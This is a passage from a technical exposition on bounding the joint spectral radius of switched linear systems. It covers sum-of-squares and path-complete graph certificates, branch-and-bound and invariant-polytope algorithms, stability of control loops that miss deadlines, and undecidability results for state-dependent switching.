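| 0.1% | 694 | 7.1 million | 2.3 · 10¹⁷ |

This does not contradict NP-hardness, because the running time is not polynomial in both n and 1/error. At 1% accuracy, d is 35 and the estimated running time grows like n²¹⁰. Reducing the error tenfold makes the exponent about ten times larger. For the matrices built from a formula with 25 variables and 100 clauses, the guarantee would require a polynomial of degree 1,864 in 2,626 variables.

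For typical matrices, the bounds are much closer to ρ than the guarantee requires. For three random 4×4 matrices, Parrilo and Jadbabaie obtained a quadratic upper bound of 9.761 and a degree-4 upper bound of 8.92. A product of two of the matrices gives a lower bound of 8.915, so the degree-4 bound is within 0.1% of ρ. The guarantee for three modes at that degree allows an error of 32%.

Wang, Maggio and Magron (2020) also report in *SparseJSR* that degrees 2 and 4 are usually enough for good bounds, while current solvers can handle higher degrees only for matrices of modest size. Their algorithm is designed for larger matrices with many zero entries. It builds a graph whose nodes are monomials and links two of them if their product occurs in the polynomials involved or is the square of a monomial in the list. After adding some more links, it splits the large matrix Q into overlapping blocks,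 one for each group of monomials that are all linked to one another. The resulting bound can be weaker than the full bound of the same degree, but it takes much less computation.

### Several ellipsoids on a graph

Instead of raising the degree, we can use several quadratic functions at once. For the scaled pair, take

V₁(x, y) = 2x² + y² and V₂(x, y) = x² + 2y².

After the first mode, the state is 0.8 · (x, x). V₁ and V₂ then both equal 0.64 · 3x² = 1.92x², which is at most 0.96 times the old value of V₁. After the second mode, both equal 1.92y², at most 0.96 times the old value of V₂. The larger of V₁ and V₂ therefore falls by at least 4% at every step. For the unscaled pair, replacing the coefficient 2 with larger and larger numbers gives bounds that approach 1.

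Ahmadi and colleagues describe all arguments of this kind with labelled graphs. Each node i has its own function Vᵢ, and an arrow from node i to node j labelled M stands for the condition Vⱼ(Mx) ≤ Vᵢ(x). A graph is path-complete if, for every finite sequence of modes, some path has those modes as its labels, in order. The conditions along such a path together limit how much the product of the modes can stretch a vector. If functions on a path-complete graph satisfy all the conditions after we divide every mode by γ, then ρ ≤ γ.

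The example uses a graph with one node per mode. From the node for mode M, an arrow labelled M leads to every node, including itself. The resulting bound is at most n^(1/4) times ρ, for any number of modes. If the modes are scaled so that some ellipsoidal norm never increases over two steps, we can define Vᵢ(x) as the squared norm of x plus the squared norm of Mᵢx. Then Vⱼ(Mᵢx) is the squared norm of Mᵢx plus the squared norm of MⱼMᵢx. The second term is at most the squared norm of x, so Vⱼ(Mᵢx) is at most Vᵢ(x). One ellipsoid per mode therefore gives a bound at least as tight as one ellipsoid for all products of length 2.

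Ahmadi and colleagues compare the methods on the pair C₁, C₂ and on three random 5×5 matrices. The last column gives the number of unknown coefficients for the 5×5 matrices.

| Method | C₁ and C₂ | Three 5×5 matrices | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ellipsoid | 1.414 | 12.5683 | 15 |
| One ellipsoid, products of length 2 | 1.189 | 11.9575 | 15 |
| One ellipsoid per mode | 1 | 11.8097 | 45 |
| Sum of squares, degree 4 | 1 | 11.8015 | 70 |
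| Lower bound from a single product | 1 | 11.8015 | none |

Some path-complete graphs give conditions that are hard to guess. For two modes, it is enough that one function never increases under any of three blocks: mode 1 alone, mode 1 followed by mode 2, and mode 2 twice. Mode 2 followed by mode 1 needs no check. This works because any sequence splits into these blocks, with at most one extra mode 2 at the start and one unfinished block at the end. On the pair (−1 −1; −4 0) and (3 3; −2 1), this test with a single quadratic function gives ρ = 3.91738, which equals the lower bound. One ellipsoid per mode gives 3.9224 and a polynomial of degree 4 gives 3.9241, even though both have more unknowns.

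Larger graphs can record more of the switching history. The De Bruijn graph of order ℓ has one node for each sequence of ℓ modes, and its bounds converge to ρ as ℓ grows. With six modes, adding one to ℓ makes the graph six times larger.

The same graphs can help design controllers. In *Robust Optimal Control of Arbitrarily Switched Systems*, Ninite, Banse and colleagues (2026) use functions on a path-complete graph to construct a feedback rule and a guaranteed upper bound on its worst-case cost.

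### Discarding products and building a polytope

Two other methods start from products of modes. Gustaf Gripenberg's branch-and-bound algorithm is a more selective version of the search through all products. It keeps track of r, the best lower bound on ρ found so far, and uses a tolerance δ chosen in advance. It extends products one mode at a time and discards a product of length k once the k-th root of its norm is at most r + δ. When no products remain, any long switching sequence splits into discarded products, each with an average growth rate of at most r + δ, followed by a remainder of limited length. Therefore ρ is at most r + δ.

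For the running pair A = (1 1; 0 1) and B = (1 0; 1 1), the algorithm finds the lower bound 1.618 at length 2. With the row-sum norm and δ = 0.013, only four products survive at each length from 2 to 19, and none survive at length 20. The algorithm examines 150 products in all and proves that ρ is at most 1.631. The full search needs all 1,048,576 products of length 20 to reach the same upper bound. This saving is not guaranteed in general, and the number of surviving products can still grow exponentially.

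The invariant polytope algorithm of Nicola Guglielmi and Vladimir Protasov can determine ρ exactly. It starts from a product of modes that seems to grow fastest per step, divides every mode by that growth per step, and takes an eigenvector of the product as the first corner of a polytope. It then applies every mode to every corner and adds any image that lies outside the convex hull of the corners and their negatives. If no image lies outside, the polytope is the unit ball of a norm that no scaled mode increases. The product's growth per step is then both a lower and an upper bound on ρ.

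For C₁ and C₂, we can start from C₁ alone, which has growth rate 1 and eigenvector (1, 1). C₂ takes (1, 1) to (1, −1). Neither mode takes these two corners or their negatives to a new point, so the polytope is a square and ρ is exactly 1. Guglielmi and Protasov proved that the algorithm stops if the chosen product has a single simple leading eigenvalue and all other products, except its repetitions and cyclic rearrangements, grow more slowly by some fixed margin. Nobody can predict how many corners the algorithm will need.

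The algorithm succeeds only if some finite product reaches ρ, so it cannot succeed on the running pair when B has the weight c = 0.7493…, where the worst sequence never repeats. Ahmadi and Jungers extend this to other certificates, showing that the set of matrices has the finiteness property if a polynomial, or the maximum or minimum of finitely many quadratic functions, certifies a bound exactly equal to ρ.

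### No fixed size of certificate is enough

Every stable switched system has a polynomial Lyapunov function of some degree. Ahmadi and Jungers prove that for every number D, there are two 2×2 matrices that form a stable system with no polynomial Lyapunov function of degree D or less. The same system has no Lyapunov function that is the maximum or minimum of at most D quadratic functions, and none whose level sets are polytopes with at most D facets. The size of these certificates therefore cannot be bounded using only the number of coordinates and the number of modes. In particular, a single semidefinite program that searches for polynomials up to a fixed degree, such as 200, cannot confirm the stability of every stable pair of 2×2 matrices.

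One proof uses the weighted running pair. At the weight c = 0.7493…, dividing both matrices by ρ makes the joint spectral radius 1, and lowering the weight slightly then makes the system stable. Suppose that polynomials of degree at most D proved stability for every lower weight, each scaled so that its largest coefficient is 1. As the weight rises back to 0.7493…, some of these polynomials converge to a limit that neither mode increases. The limit must also be positive at every nonzero state. If it were zero in one direction, it would be zero in the infinitely many directions that products of the modes reach from there. But a nonzero polynomial in two variables with all terms of the same degree can be zero in only finitely many directions. The limit would then prove the bound ρ ≤ 1 exactly, so some finite product would reach ρ, which is impossible at this weight.

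Another proof uses a family of pairs of 2×2 matrices that depends on one number t. Kozyakin showed that as t approaches zero, the system alternates between stable and unstable infinitely often. For any fixed D, a pair has a polynomial Lyapunov function of degree at most D exactly when its matrix entries satisfy a finite combination of polynomial inequalities. Such a combination can change between true and false only finitely many times along this family, so it cannot be equivalent to stability.

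Ahmadi and Jungers also tested how quickly the required degree grows, using matrices that Lagarias and Wang introduced. One mode rotates the state by 90/k degrees and shrinks it slightly. The other moves the first coordinate into the second, enlarges it and sets the first to zero. The worst sequence rotates k times and then applies the other mode once. They scaled the matrices so that ρ = 1 − 1/(1,000k). For k = 7, where the worst product has only eight factors, no polynomial of degree below 24 proves stability. Beyond that, the solver had problems with numerical accuracy.

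In all these examples ρ is close to 1, and the general guarantee explains why. For two modes, a polynomial of degree 2d is always enough if ρ is below 2^(−1/(2d)). This means degree 4 at ρ = 0.8 and degree 70 at ρ = 0.99. For the example with k = 7, where ρ is 0.99986, the guarantee gives degree 4,852, though the degree needed may be far lower. The guarantee can't fix the degree in advance from ρ itself, because ρ is the unknown that the test is meant to bound, but a designer who requires ρ to be at most 0.95, for instance, has a fixed limit on the degree.

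Ahmadi and Jungers also claim that no algorithm can compute a sufficient degree from the matrix entries. They derive this from the undecidability of ρ ≤ 1, which does not seem to be enough to prove it. If an algorithm could decide stability, we could compute a sufficient degree for each stable system by trying degrees in turn until we found a Lyapunov function. Their claim would therefore imply that stability is undecidable, which is still an open question. The undecidability of ρ ≤ 1 does imply the weaker result that no algorithm can compute, for every set with ρ ≤ 1, a single degree that is enough for all slightly shrunken copies of the set. Otherwise, we could use Tarski's procedure with that degree to decide whether ρ ≤ 1.

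### Enlarging the graph only where it helps

No fixed graph with one quadratic function per node works for every system, so a practical algorithm has to decide where to add nodes. Increasing the order of a De Bruijn graph splits every node. *Iterative graph lifting for automatic design of path-complete stability certificates* instead describes an algorithm that starts with a small path-complete graph and uses the solver's output to choose which node to split.

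After computing the best bound γ for the current graph, the algorithm marks the tight arrows, whose conditions hold with equality for at least one direction of the state. Removing the other arrows would not change γ. If no node has more than one tight arrow leaving it, the tight arrows that determine γ form a cycle. On a single cycle, the best bound equals the growth rate of the product of the modes along it, which is also a lower bound on ρ. In that case γ equals ρ, and the algorithm stops.

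Otherwise, the algorithm picks a node with the most tight arrows leaving it and replaces it with one copy for each node its arrows lead to. Each copy keeps only the arrows to its own successor, and every arrow into the old node leads to all the copies. The new graph is still path-complete, and its bound is never worse, since giving every copy the old function still satisfies all the conditions. The algorithm does not split nodes with at most one tight outgoing arrow, because doing so cannot improve the bound.

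The exactness test assumes that some set of quadratic functions achieves the best bound. No set does so for C₁ and C₂ on the two-node graph, where the bounds approach 1 without reaching it. There is also no proof that the algorithm always stops or that its bounds converge to ρ.

Ninite and Jungers tested their algorithm on 500 random systems of six 2×2 matrices. They ran it until successive bounds differed by less than 10⁻⁵ or the exactness test succeeded, then looked for the smallest De Bruijn graph that gave an equally good bound. Their graph was never larger, but it was smaller in only 46 of the 500 cases. A small De Bruijn graph was enough for most of the systems, and on those the new algorithm was slightly slower, though it took less than a second.

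On hard systems, the new algorithm used much smaller graphs and took much less time. In one case, it needed 36 nodes and 216 arrows, while the De Bruijn graph had 7,776 nodes and 46,656 arrows. The longest De Bruijn computation took 2,165 seconds, compared with 10.5 seconds for the new algorithm. In a further test on selected hard systems, De Bruijn graphs did not match the new algorithm's bounds within 30 minutes.

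| Modes | Bound, node splitting | Nodes | Bound, De Bruijn | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.82388 | 25 | 1.82476 | 4,096 |
| 6 | 2.31039 | 26 | 2.31065 | 1,296 |
| 8 | 2.09257 | 29 | 2.09288 | 512 |
| 10 | 2.5635 | 73 | 2.58689 | 1,000 |

The new algorithm took at most 40 seconds on each of these systems. With four, six and eight modes, its bounds are lower by 0.05% or less, which matters only if the scaled system is very close to the limit of stability. With ten modes, the difference is 0.9%.

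## A control loop that misses deadlines

Bounds on ρ can show how many late computations a digital control loop can tolerate. The computer that runs the controller usually runs other programs too, and a burst of interrupts or a slow memory access can delay the controller's result past its deadline. The state evolves by one matrix in periods when the controller finishes in time (a hit) and by another when it does not (a miss).

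### From a plant and a gain to a set of matrices

The plant again obeys x(t+1) = F x(t) + G u(t). At the start of each period the controller reads the state, and its result becomes the command for the next period, so u(t+1) = K x(t). Industry often builds in this delay of one period because it makes the timing predictable. If we put the state and the current command into one vector (x, u), a hit applies the matrix

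A_H = (F G; K 0).

After a miss there is no new command, so the designer has to choose what the actuator does. It can set the command to zero or hold the previous one, which gives

A_M = (F G; 0 0) or A_M = (F G; 0 I).

Arbitrary switching between A_H and A_M would include missing every deadline forever, and no unstable plant survives that. Suppose instead that the computer guarantees at most m − 1 misses in a row. Every sequence then splits into blocks, each with up to m − 1 misses followed by a hit, and the blocks may follow one another in any order. Maggio, Hamann and colleagues (2020), in *Control-System Stability Under Consecutive Deadline Misses Constraints*, conclude that the loop is stable exactly when the set

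{A_H, A_H A_M, A_H A_M², …, A_H A_Mᵐ⁻¹}

has ρ below 1. Here ρ measures growth per block instead of per period, but this does not affect whether it is below 1. An unfinished block at the end can enlarge the state only by a bounded factor.

For a small example, take F = 1.2, G = 1 and K = −0.36. Without control the state grows by 20% per period. With no misses the loop is stable, since A_H = (1.2 1; −0.36 0) has 0.6 as its only eigenvalue. If the actuator goes to zero on a miss, then

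A_H A_M = (1.44 1.2; −0.432 −0.36),

whose eigenvalues are 1.08 and 0. Alternating hits and misses therefore makes the state grow by 8% every two periods, so this loop cannot tolerate even isolated misses in every other period.

If the actuator holds the previous command, the upper-right entry of A_H A_M becomes 2.2 and the others stay the same. The quadratic function

V(x, u) = 2.16x² + 9xu + 11u²

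now proves stability. A miss followed by a hit multiplies V by exactly 0.432, and a hit alone multiplies it by at most 0.68.

Holding fails if five misses in a row are allowed. Repeating five misses and three hits makes the loop unstable, because that block has spectral radius 1.07. The obvious test, repeating five misses and one hit, does not reveal the instability, because without the two extra hits the spectral radius is 0.95 and the state shrinks. Maggio and colleagues also found loops that were stable when n misses and one hit repeated forever but unstable when the number of misses could vary up to n.

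### How many misses in a row

The designer also has to decide what happens to the late computation. The computer can kill it and start afresh, let it finish and skip the next one, or let it finish and queue the next one behind it. With skipping, the late result uses an old measurement, so the state vector has to store that measurement and the matrices get larger. Queuing adds matrices to the set, because the queued computation may or may not finish in time.

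Maggio and colleagues tested all six combinations on two plants, using a standard toolbox to bound ρ. The first was unstable, with two state variables, roughly modeling a vehicle like a Segway, and was sampled every 10 milliseconds. The second was an electric steering motor from an industrial case study, sampled every 10 microseconds. The table gives the largest number of consecutive misses for which the upper bound on ρ was below 1.

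| Command on a miss | Late computation | Unstable plant | Steering motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Kill | 1 | any number |
| Zero | Skip the next | 1 | 17 |
| Zero | Queue the next | 1 | 1 |
| Hold | Kill | 5 | 2 |
| Hold | Skip the next | 2 | 1 |
| Hold | Queue the next | 0 | 0 |

In all but one of the cases with a limit, allowing one more miss pushed the lower bound above 1, so the limit is exact. The exception is the unstable plant with holding and killing, where six and seven misses remain undecided and the loop is provably unstable at eight.

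After a missed deadline, neither setting the command to zero nor holding the last one is always better. The steering motor is stable without control, so a zero command does no harm however long it lasts, provided the next result uses a fresh measurement. For the unstable plant, holding the last correction works better.

### Rules about windows of time

A limit on consecutive misses allows hits and misses to alternate forever. Schedulers can often guarantee something stronger, such as at most r misses in any s consecutive periods. Real-time engineers call such guarantees weakly hard. The switching is then constrained, because whether a miss can occur depends on earlier hits and misses.

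In the example with a zero command, misses are harmless if they are far enough apart. After each miss u is zero, so x alone describes the state. If j hits separate that miss from the next, the block made up of those hits and the next miss multiplies x by (j + 2) · 0.6^(j+1). No mixture of such blocks grows faster per period than the fastest-growing block repeated, as with the pairs that contain a rank-one matrix.

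| Rule | Worst repeated pattern | Growth per period |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | miss | 1.200 |
| At most 1 miss in any 2 periods | miss, hit | 1.039 |
| At most 1 miss in any 3 periods | miss, hit, hit | 0.952 |
| At most 1 miss in any 4 periods | miss, hit, hit, hit | 0.897 |

Every row uses the same two matrices. Restricting their order to at most one miss in three periods makes an unstable system stable.

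For larger systems we need a method that works without such a formula. Vreman, Pazzaglia and colleagues (2022), in *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints*, encode the rule in an automaton, a graph whose nodes record as much of the recent past as the rule needs. For at most one miss in three periods, three nodes are enough:

- at node 1, the last two periods were hits, so a hit leads back to node 1 and a miss leads to node 2;
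- at node 2, the last period was a miss, so only a hit is allowed, and it leads to node 3;
- at node 3, the last miss was two periods ago, so again only a hit is allowed, and it leads to node 1.

Lifting turns the constrained system into an ordinary one. The new state vector has one compartment for each node, with the original state in the current node's compartment and zeros in the others. If S_H and S_M are the 0–1 matrices that describe the arrows for a hit and a miss, the lifted modes are the Kronecker products S_H ⊗ A_H and S_M ⊗ A_M. Each mode multiplies the contents of a compartment by the original matrix and moves the result along the matching arrow. If there is no such arrow, the contents become zero.

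Every forbidden sequence therefore gives a zero product, and every allowed sequence gives the same growth as before. The lifted modes may follow one another in any order, and their ρ equals the worst growth rate under the rule. In the example, they are a pair of 6×6 matrices with ρ = 0.952. All the usual methods for computing bounds apply to them.

### What the bounds certified

Vreman and colleagues applied this to a plant with three state coordinates, typical of the process industry, under a standard proportional-integral controller. They compared the toolbox's bounds with sum-of-squares bounds, in full (dense) form and in the sparse form of Wang and colleagues. The toolbox's bounds alone could not determine stability, since all the lower bounds were below 1 and all the upper bounds were above 1. The table shows the best sum-of-squares upper bounds.

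| Misses allowed | Kill, zero | Kill, hold | Skip, zero | Skip, hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.070 | 1.029 | 0.924 | 0.958 |
| 1 in 3 | 0.995 | 0.971 | 0.974 | 0.988 |
| 1 in 6 | 0.920 | 0.942 | 0.946 | 0.927 |
| 2 in 3 | 1.124 | 1.085 | 1.034 | 1.070 |
| 2 in 5 | 1.039 | 1.002 | 0.999 | 1.038 |
| 2 in 6 | 1.007 | 0.974 | 1.007 | 0.991 |

One miss in three periods is safe under all four responses, since all four bounds are below 1.

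With skipping and a zero command, the bound rises from 0.924 to 0.974 when the rule tightens from one miss in two periods to one in three. The true growth rate cannot rise, because the looser rule already allows every sequence that the tighter one does. Vreman and colleagues prove this as a general theorem. The bound rises because the tighter rule needs a larger automaton, which makes the lifted matrices larger and the same method less accurate. By the theorem, the bound of 0.924 holds for both rules. The theorem also shows that the loop is stable under two misses in six periods with the same response, because two in five is already certified. For two in six, the dense method ran out of memory and the sparse one gave an inconclusive bound of 1.007.

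### Larger matrices and sparse bounds

Lifted matrices and matrices that store old measurements consist mostly of zeros. Deadline misses originally motivated SparseJSR, an algorithm by Wang and colleagues. They tested it on randomly generated control loops with at most four misses in a row (m = 5), comparing sparse and dense quadratic bounds on two loops of each size. They used a laptop processor with 8 GB of memory.

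| State coordinates | Sparse method | Dense method |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 seconds | 9–10 seconds |
| 40 | 9–10 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 60 | 30 seconds | 30–34 minutes |
| 80 | 85 seconds | more than an hour |
| 110 | almost 5 minutes | out of memory |

Wherever both methods finished, their bounds agreed to within 0.0001. The bounds determined the stability of all 20 loops, even with 110 coordinates. Three loops had an upper bound below 1, so they are stable, and the other 17 had a lower bound above 1, so they are unstable.

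In a second test, Wang and colleagues used polynomials of degree 4 on ten loops with 6 to 24 coordinates and up to ten misses in a row. The sparse method took less than four seconds on every loop. The dense method took 19 minutes with 12 coordinates and did not finish on anything larger. Where the dense method finished, the sparse upper bounds were at most about 0.001 higher than the dense ones. The sparse upper bounds proved seven of the loops stable, and lower bounds proved two unstable. The remaining loop, with nine misses allowed, was left undecided because the bounds placed its ρ between 0.9911 and 1.0002.

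The sparse bounds are not always this tight. On random pairs of sparse matrices with up to 100 coordinates, some were about 5% higher than the dense ones. In the tests by Vreman and colleagues, the sparse method sometimes failed to certify stability where the dense method succeeded, because its bound was above 1. For one miss in four periods with killing and holding, the dense bound was 0.957 and the sparse bound was 1.025. For two misses in five with skipping and a zero command, the sparse method was 78 times faster, but its bound was 1.005 instead of 0.999.

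### Designing the controller for the rule

So far the controller has been designed without considering the misses. Seidel, Maggio and Allgöwer (2026), in *A Controller Synthesis Framework for Weakly-Hard Control Systems*, use the rule limiting misses when they design the controller. Each arrow in their graph leads from one completed computation to the next, rather than from one period to the next, and is labelled with the number of misses in between. A rule of at most one miss in three periods then needs only two nodes. In general, a rule of at most r misses in s periods needs C(s − 1, r) nodes and C(s, r) arrows, where C(s, r) is the number of ways to choose r periods out of s. Seven misses in ten periods therefore needs 36 nodes, and ten in twenty needs 92,378.

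Each node has its own quadratic Lyapunov function and each arrow gives one condition, as with path-complete graphs, except that only the allowed sequences need a path. A semidefinite program searches for these functions and the controller's gain together, while minimising an upper bound γ on how strongly the loop can amplify disturbances. The gain can be the same at every node, or each node can have its own so that the controller responds to the recent pattern of misses. If the search fails, a stabilising controller may still exist.

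Seidel and colleagues tested their controllers on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor balances upright by turning the arm it is attached to. They compared these with the pendulum's original controller and with a linear quadratic regulator, a standard optimal design that ignores misses. Misses occurred either half the time or every time the rule allowed one. Each entry in the table is the share of time the pendulum stayed within about 11 degrees of upright, averaged over 100 experiments of 25,000 periods of 5 milliseconds.

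| Response and rule | Misses when allowed | Original | Quadratic regulator | Single gain | One gain per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill, hold, 3 in 5 | half | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Kill, hold, 3 in 5 | all | 0.82 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Kill, zero, 7 in 10 | half | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Kill, zero, 7 in 10 | all | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Skip, zero, 3 in 5 | half | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

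The new designs are clearly better when the actuator holds its command. When the command is zero instead, the original controller does about as well as they do. In the last row, it also moves the pendulum much less: its mean squared angular velocity is 1.8, compared with 10.2 and 5.8 for the new designs. In the first two rows, the regulator does worse when it misses fewer deadlines. Irregular misses can therefore be more harmful than frequent ones, as in the example with five misses and extra hits.

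The certificates do not match the experiments closely. For three misses in five, the original controller has a certificate but sometimes let the pendulum fall. Its γ is a poor 299, compared with 7.8 and 6.2 for the new designs. For seven misses in ten, it has no certificate but kept the pendulum up 96% of the time. A certificate applies to the linear model, and the real pendulum is nonlinear. Stability is also a weak guide to performance. Vreman, Cervin and Maggio (2021) reached a similar conclusion from 133 benchmark plants, where bursts of misses degraded control to very different degrees depending on how the actuator responded.

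### When the guarantee fails

These certificates apply only if the computer keeps to the rule. Maggio and colleagues report that many industrial systems are designed for a processor load above 80% to save money, and that engineers plan for average running times plus a safety margin. Deadline misses then tend to come in bursts during short overloads.

Killing a late computation let the steering motor tolerate the most misses, but it may also make the number of misses harder to limit, because the next computation starts from similar data and may well be late too. Killing also requires the computer to undo any partial updates cleanly, and Seidel and colleagues note that common operating systems do not support it without extra programming. A computation that is allowed to continue will usually finish within the next few periods, unless a bug keeps it running forever.

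A stability certificate that assumes a strict rule on missed deadlines no longer applies once an overload breaks that rule, and the loop may fail the stability test under a rule loose enough to allow the overload. *Convergence Rate Abstractions for Weakly-Hard Real-Time Control* (Gaukler, Rheinfels et al., 2019) describes a system that normally misses one deadline in ten, with rare episodes of four in ten. It would be unstable if it missed four in ten forever, but it recovers from short episodes. The paper proposes tracking an upper bound on the size of the state, which rises when the controller misses deadlines and falls when it runs normally. A scheduler can update this bound as the system runs and give the controller more processor time when the bound gets too high.

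The function V from the small example can serve as such a counter when the actuator holds its command. Each miss multiplies V by at most 2.26 and each hit by at most 0.68. Ten periods with four misses can enlarge V by a factor of about 2.5, while ten periods with one miss shrink it to 7% of its value or less. This proves that the loop recovers from any finite overload once misses become rare enough, even with no fixed limit on consecutive misses. The counter is conservative, since it proves long-run stability only if fewer than about 32% of periods are misses, although this loop is stable even when every second period is a miss.

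## Two controllers with a handover rule that reads the state

Missed deadlines depend on what else the computer is doing. A handover between two controllers more often depends on the plant itself, as when a backup takes over because an angle or a speed has passed some limit. The simplest rule of this kind uses one linear function of the state, cᵀx, where c is a fixed vector. Controller 1 acts when cᵀx is at least zero and controller 2 acts when it is negative, so

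x(t+1) = A₊x(t) if cᵀx(t) ≥ 0, and x(t+1) = A₋x(t) if cᵀx(t) < 0.

The rule gives each starting state exactly one trajectory, whereas arbitrary switching allows many. If ρ is below 1 for the pair A₊, A₋, the system is stable under every rule. A system with ρ above 1 may also be stable, because its rule may never produce the worst switching sequence.

The running pair A = a · (1 1; 0 1) and B = a · (1 0; 1 1) shows both possibilities at a = 0.7, where ρ is 1.13. Suppose first that A acts when the second coordinate is at least zero, and B acts otherwise. A shrinks the second coordinate without changing its sign, so once A acts, it acts forever. If B raises the second coordinate to zero or above, A takes over permanently. Every trajectory therefore has at most one handover and tends to zero.

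Now suppose A acts when the second coordinate is at least as large as the first. From any state with two positive coordinates, A makes the first coordinate the larger one, and B then makes the second the larger one. The modes therefore alternate forever. This is the worst sequence, and the state grows by 13% per step.

### A starting value that dictates the switching

In these two examples, a few lines of reasoning settle what the rule does. Blondel and Tsitsiklis proved in their 2000 paper that no algorithm can do this for every system of this form. They take any two matrices A₊ and A₋ acting on a vector z, and add two scalar states, v and y, whose only purpose is to control the switching:

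- v(t+1) = v(t)/4;
- y(t+1) = y(t)/2 − v(t)/4 if y(t) ≥ 0, and y(t)/2 + v(t)/4 if y(t) < 0;
- z(t+1) = A₊z(t) if y(t) ≥ 0, and A₋z(t) if y(t) < 0.

The full state is (v, y, z), and the rule depends only on the sign of y. If v starts at 1, it equals 4⁻ᵗ after t steps. Multiplying the equation for y by 2^(t+1) shows that 2ᵗ · y(t) falls by 2^−(t+1) when y is at least zero, and rises by the same amount when y is negative. The changes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and each one moves the value towards zero or past it. Starting from y = 0.3 gives the following steps.

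| Step t | y(t) | 2ᵗ · y(t) | Sign | Next change to 2ᵗ · y(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | + | −1/2 |
| 1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | − | +1/4 |
| 2 | 0.0125 | 0.05 | + | −1/8 |
| 3 | −0.009375 | −0.075 | − | +1/16 |
| 4 | −0.00078125 | −0.0125 | − | +1/32 |

The signs are the binary digits of (1 + y)/2 for the starting value of y, with 1 for plus and 0 for minus. Here y starts at 0.3, so (1 + y)/2 is 0.65, which is 0.10100110… in binary.

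We can produce a chosen sequence of signs by starting y at ±1/2 ± 1/4 ± 1/8 ⋯ with those signs. The terms after any term add up to at most its size, so they cannot reverse its sign. For example, 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/8 − ⋯ equals 1/3, so starting y at 1/3 makes the two modes alternate forever. The only sequences that never occur are those with a minus followed only by pluses, because the sum from that minus onwards is zero and the rule counts zero as a plus. Binary has the same ambiguity, since 0.0111… and 0.1000… are the same number.

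The rule can therefore apply almost any switching sequence to z, even though it is fixed and fully known. For the pairs of matrices built from probabilistic automata, the missing sequences do not affect the argument. If their products are unbounded, repeating one word and the restart makes the state grow without limit. This periodic sequence uses both modes infinitely often, so some starting value of y produces it. If the products are bounded, so is every trajectory, since v and y always tend to zero. An algorithm that decided whether all trajectories stay bounded would therefore decide whether the products do, which is impossible. Rote's later bounds give 35×35 pairs, so the problem is already undecidable with 37 state coordinates.

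### Convergence to zero

Stability is stronger than boundedness because it requires every trajectory to tend to zero. The same construction first appeared in *Complexity of stability and controllability of elementary hybrid systems* (Blondel and Tsitsiklis, 1999). A hybrid system combines a continuous state with a discrete choice, here the choice of controller. In the constructed system, every trajectory tends to zero exactly when A₊ and A₋ have ρ below 1. An algorithm that decided stability under known linear thresholds would therefore also decide whether ρ < 1. It is an open question whether any algorithm can do that, and if none can, stability under these thresholds is undecidable too.

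Deciding whether ρ is below 1 is NP-hard, so this problem is NP-hard too. The 1999 paper points out that a linear plant with two linear controllers, chosen by the sign of one coordinate, is a system of this kind. It also gives a second proof of NP-hardness that does not depend on binary digits of ever smaller place value.

The second proof stores the switching sequence in a register. For a SAT formula with n variables, the register has n + 2 places, one for each step in a pass of tokens through the graphs. At each step, the sign of the number in the first place selects the matrix for "true" or the matrix for "false". Every number then moves forward one place, and the last place receives the total of all the entries of z, with the sign that was just used. After n + 2 steps, the register holds the same pattern of signs as before.

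Both matrices are first multiplied by a factor η chosen so that η^(n+2) lies between 1/(m − 1/3) and 1/(m − 2/3). If an assignment satisfies every clause, a register loaded with that assignment keeps reproducing it, and each pass multiplies z by at least m/(m − 1/3), so z grows. If no assignment does, each pass multiplies z by at most (m − 1)/(m − 2/3) in the long run, whatever the register holds, so z shrinks and the register's contents shrink with it. For three clauses, these factors are 1.125 and 0.857. With three variables, z has 16 coordinates and the register has 5.

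The printed proof relies on the same overly strong claim about single blocks of n + 2 steps as the original SAT paper, but the long-run bound is enough to prove convergence.

Blondel and Tsitsiklis prove their theorem for blends of the two matrices as well as for a sharp threshold. The weights in the blend depend on cᵀx, and the weighting function must be non-constant and lie between its limits at −∞ and +∞. This covers smooth transitions, including the S-shaped functions used in neural networks. The proof can also be adapted to boundedness and to stability near the origin. For a sharp threshold through the origin, considering only small states does not make the problem easier, because doubling the starting state doubles the whole trajectory and leaves the handover times unchanged.

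A designer who can also influence the handover faces an undecidable problem. In the same paper, Blondel and Tsitsiklis add a scalar state that stores the latest command, and its sign determines which of two matrices acts on the rest of the state. They then ask whether, for every starting state, some sequence of commands brings the state exactly to zero. If so, we can find a product of the matrices that sends the first unit vector to zero, extend it to send the second to zero as well, and continue until the product is the zero matrix. The answer is therefore yes exactly when the pair is mortal, meaning that some product of the two matrices is zero. No algorithm can decide this for all pairs of 48×48 integer matrices. The stored command adds one coordinate, so the system has 49.

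### How contrived the constructions are

A controller built around v and y would be impractical, because after 25 steps v is below 10⁻¹⁵ and the sign of y depends on differences of that size. The undecidability proof requires the starting state to be an exact real number, with infinitely many binary digits that each control one step.

Ordinary double-precision numbers cannot represent such a state exactly, because they keep only 53 significant binary digits. For example, if the construction uses the running pair at a = 0.7 and starts from v = 1, y = 1/3 and z = (1, 1), the modes alternate in exact arithmetic and z grows without limit. A double-precision simulation starts from a y slightly below 1/3. It alternates for 56 steps and then keeps applying B, so the larger coordinate of z rises to about 1,400 and then decays.

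Noise also undermines the proof. Suppose an opponent can add a small disturbance to every coordinate at every step. Once y is smaller than the disturbance, the opponent can choose the sign of y and so produce any switching sequence. The opponent can also keep pushing z outwards. If ρ is below 1, z stays bounded because the modes shrink each push faster than new ones accumulate. If ρ is 1 or more, the opponent can choose modes that stop earlier pushes from dying out, and the pushes add up without limit. The system therefore stays bounded under such noise exactly when ρ < 1. All the pairs built from automata have ρ ≥ 1, so none of them stays bounded, and the outcome no longer depends on the automaton. This leaves the open question of whether ρ < 1 is decidable, and the NP-hardness result.

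The undecidability proof also depends on allowing no margin of error. For arbitrary switching, a designer who computes ρ to within 0.005 and accepts only estimates below 0.995 will always get an answer and never accept an unstable system, but will reject some stable systems with ρ just below 1.

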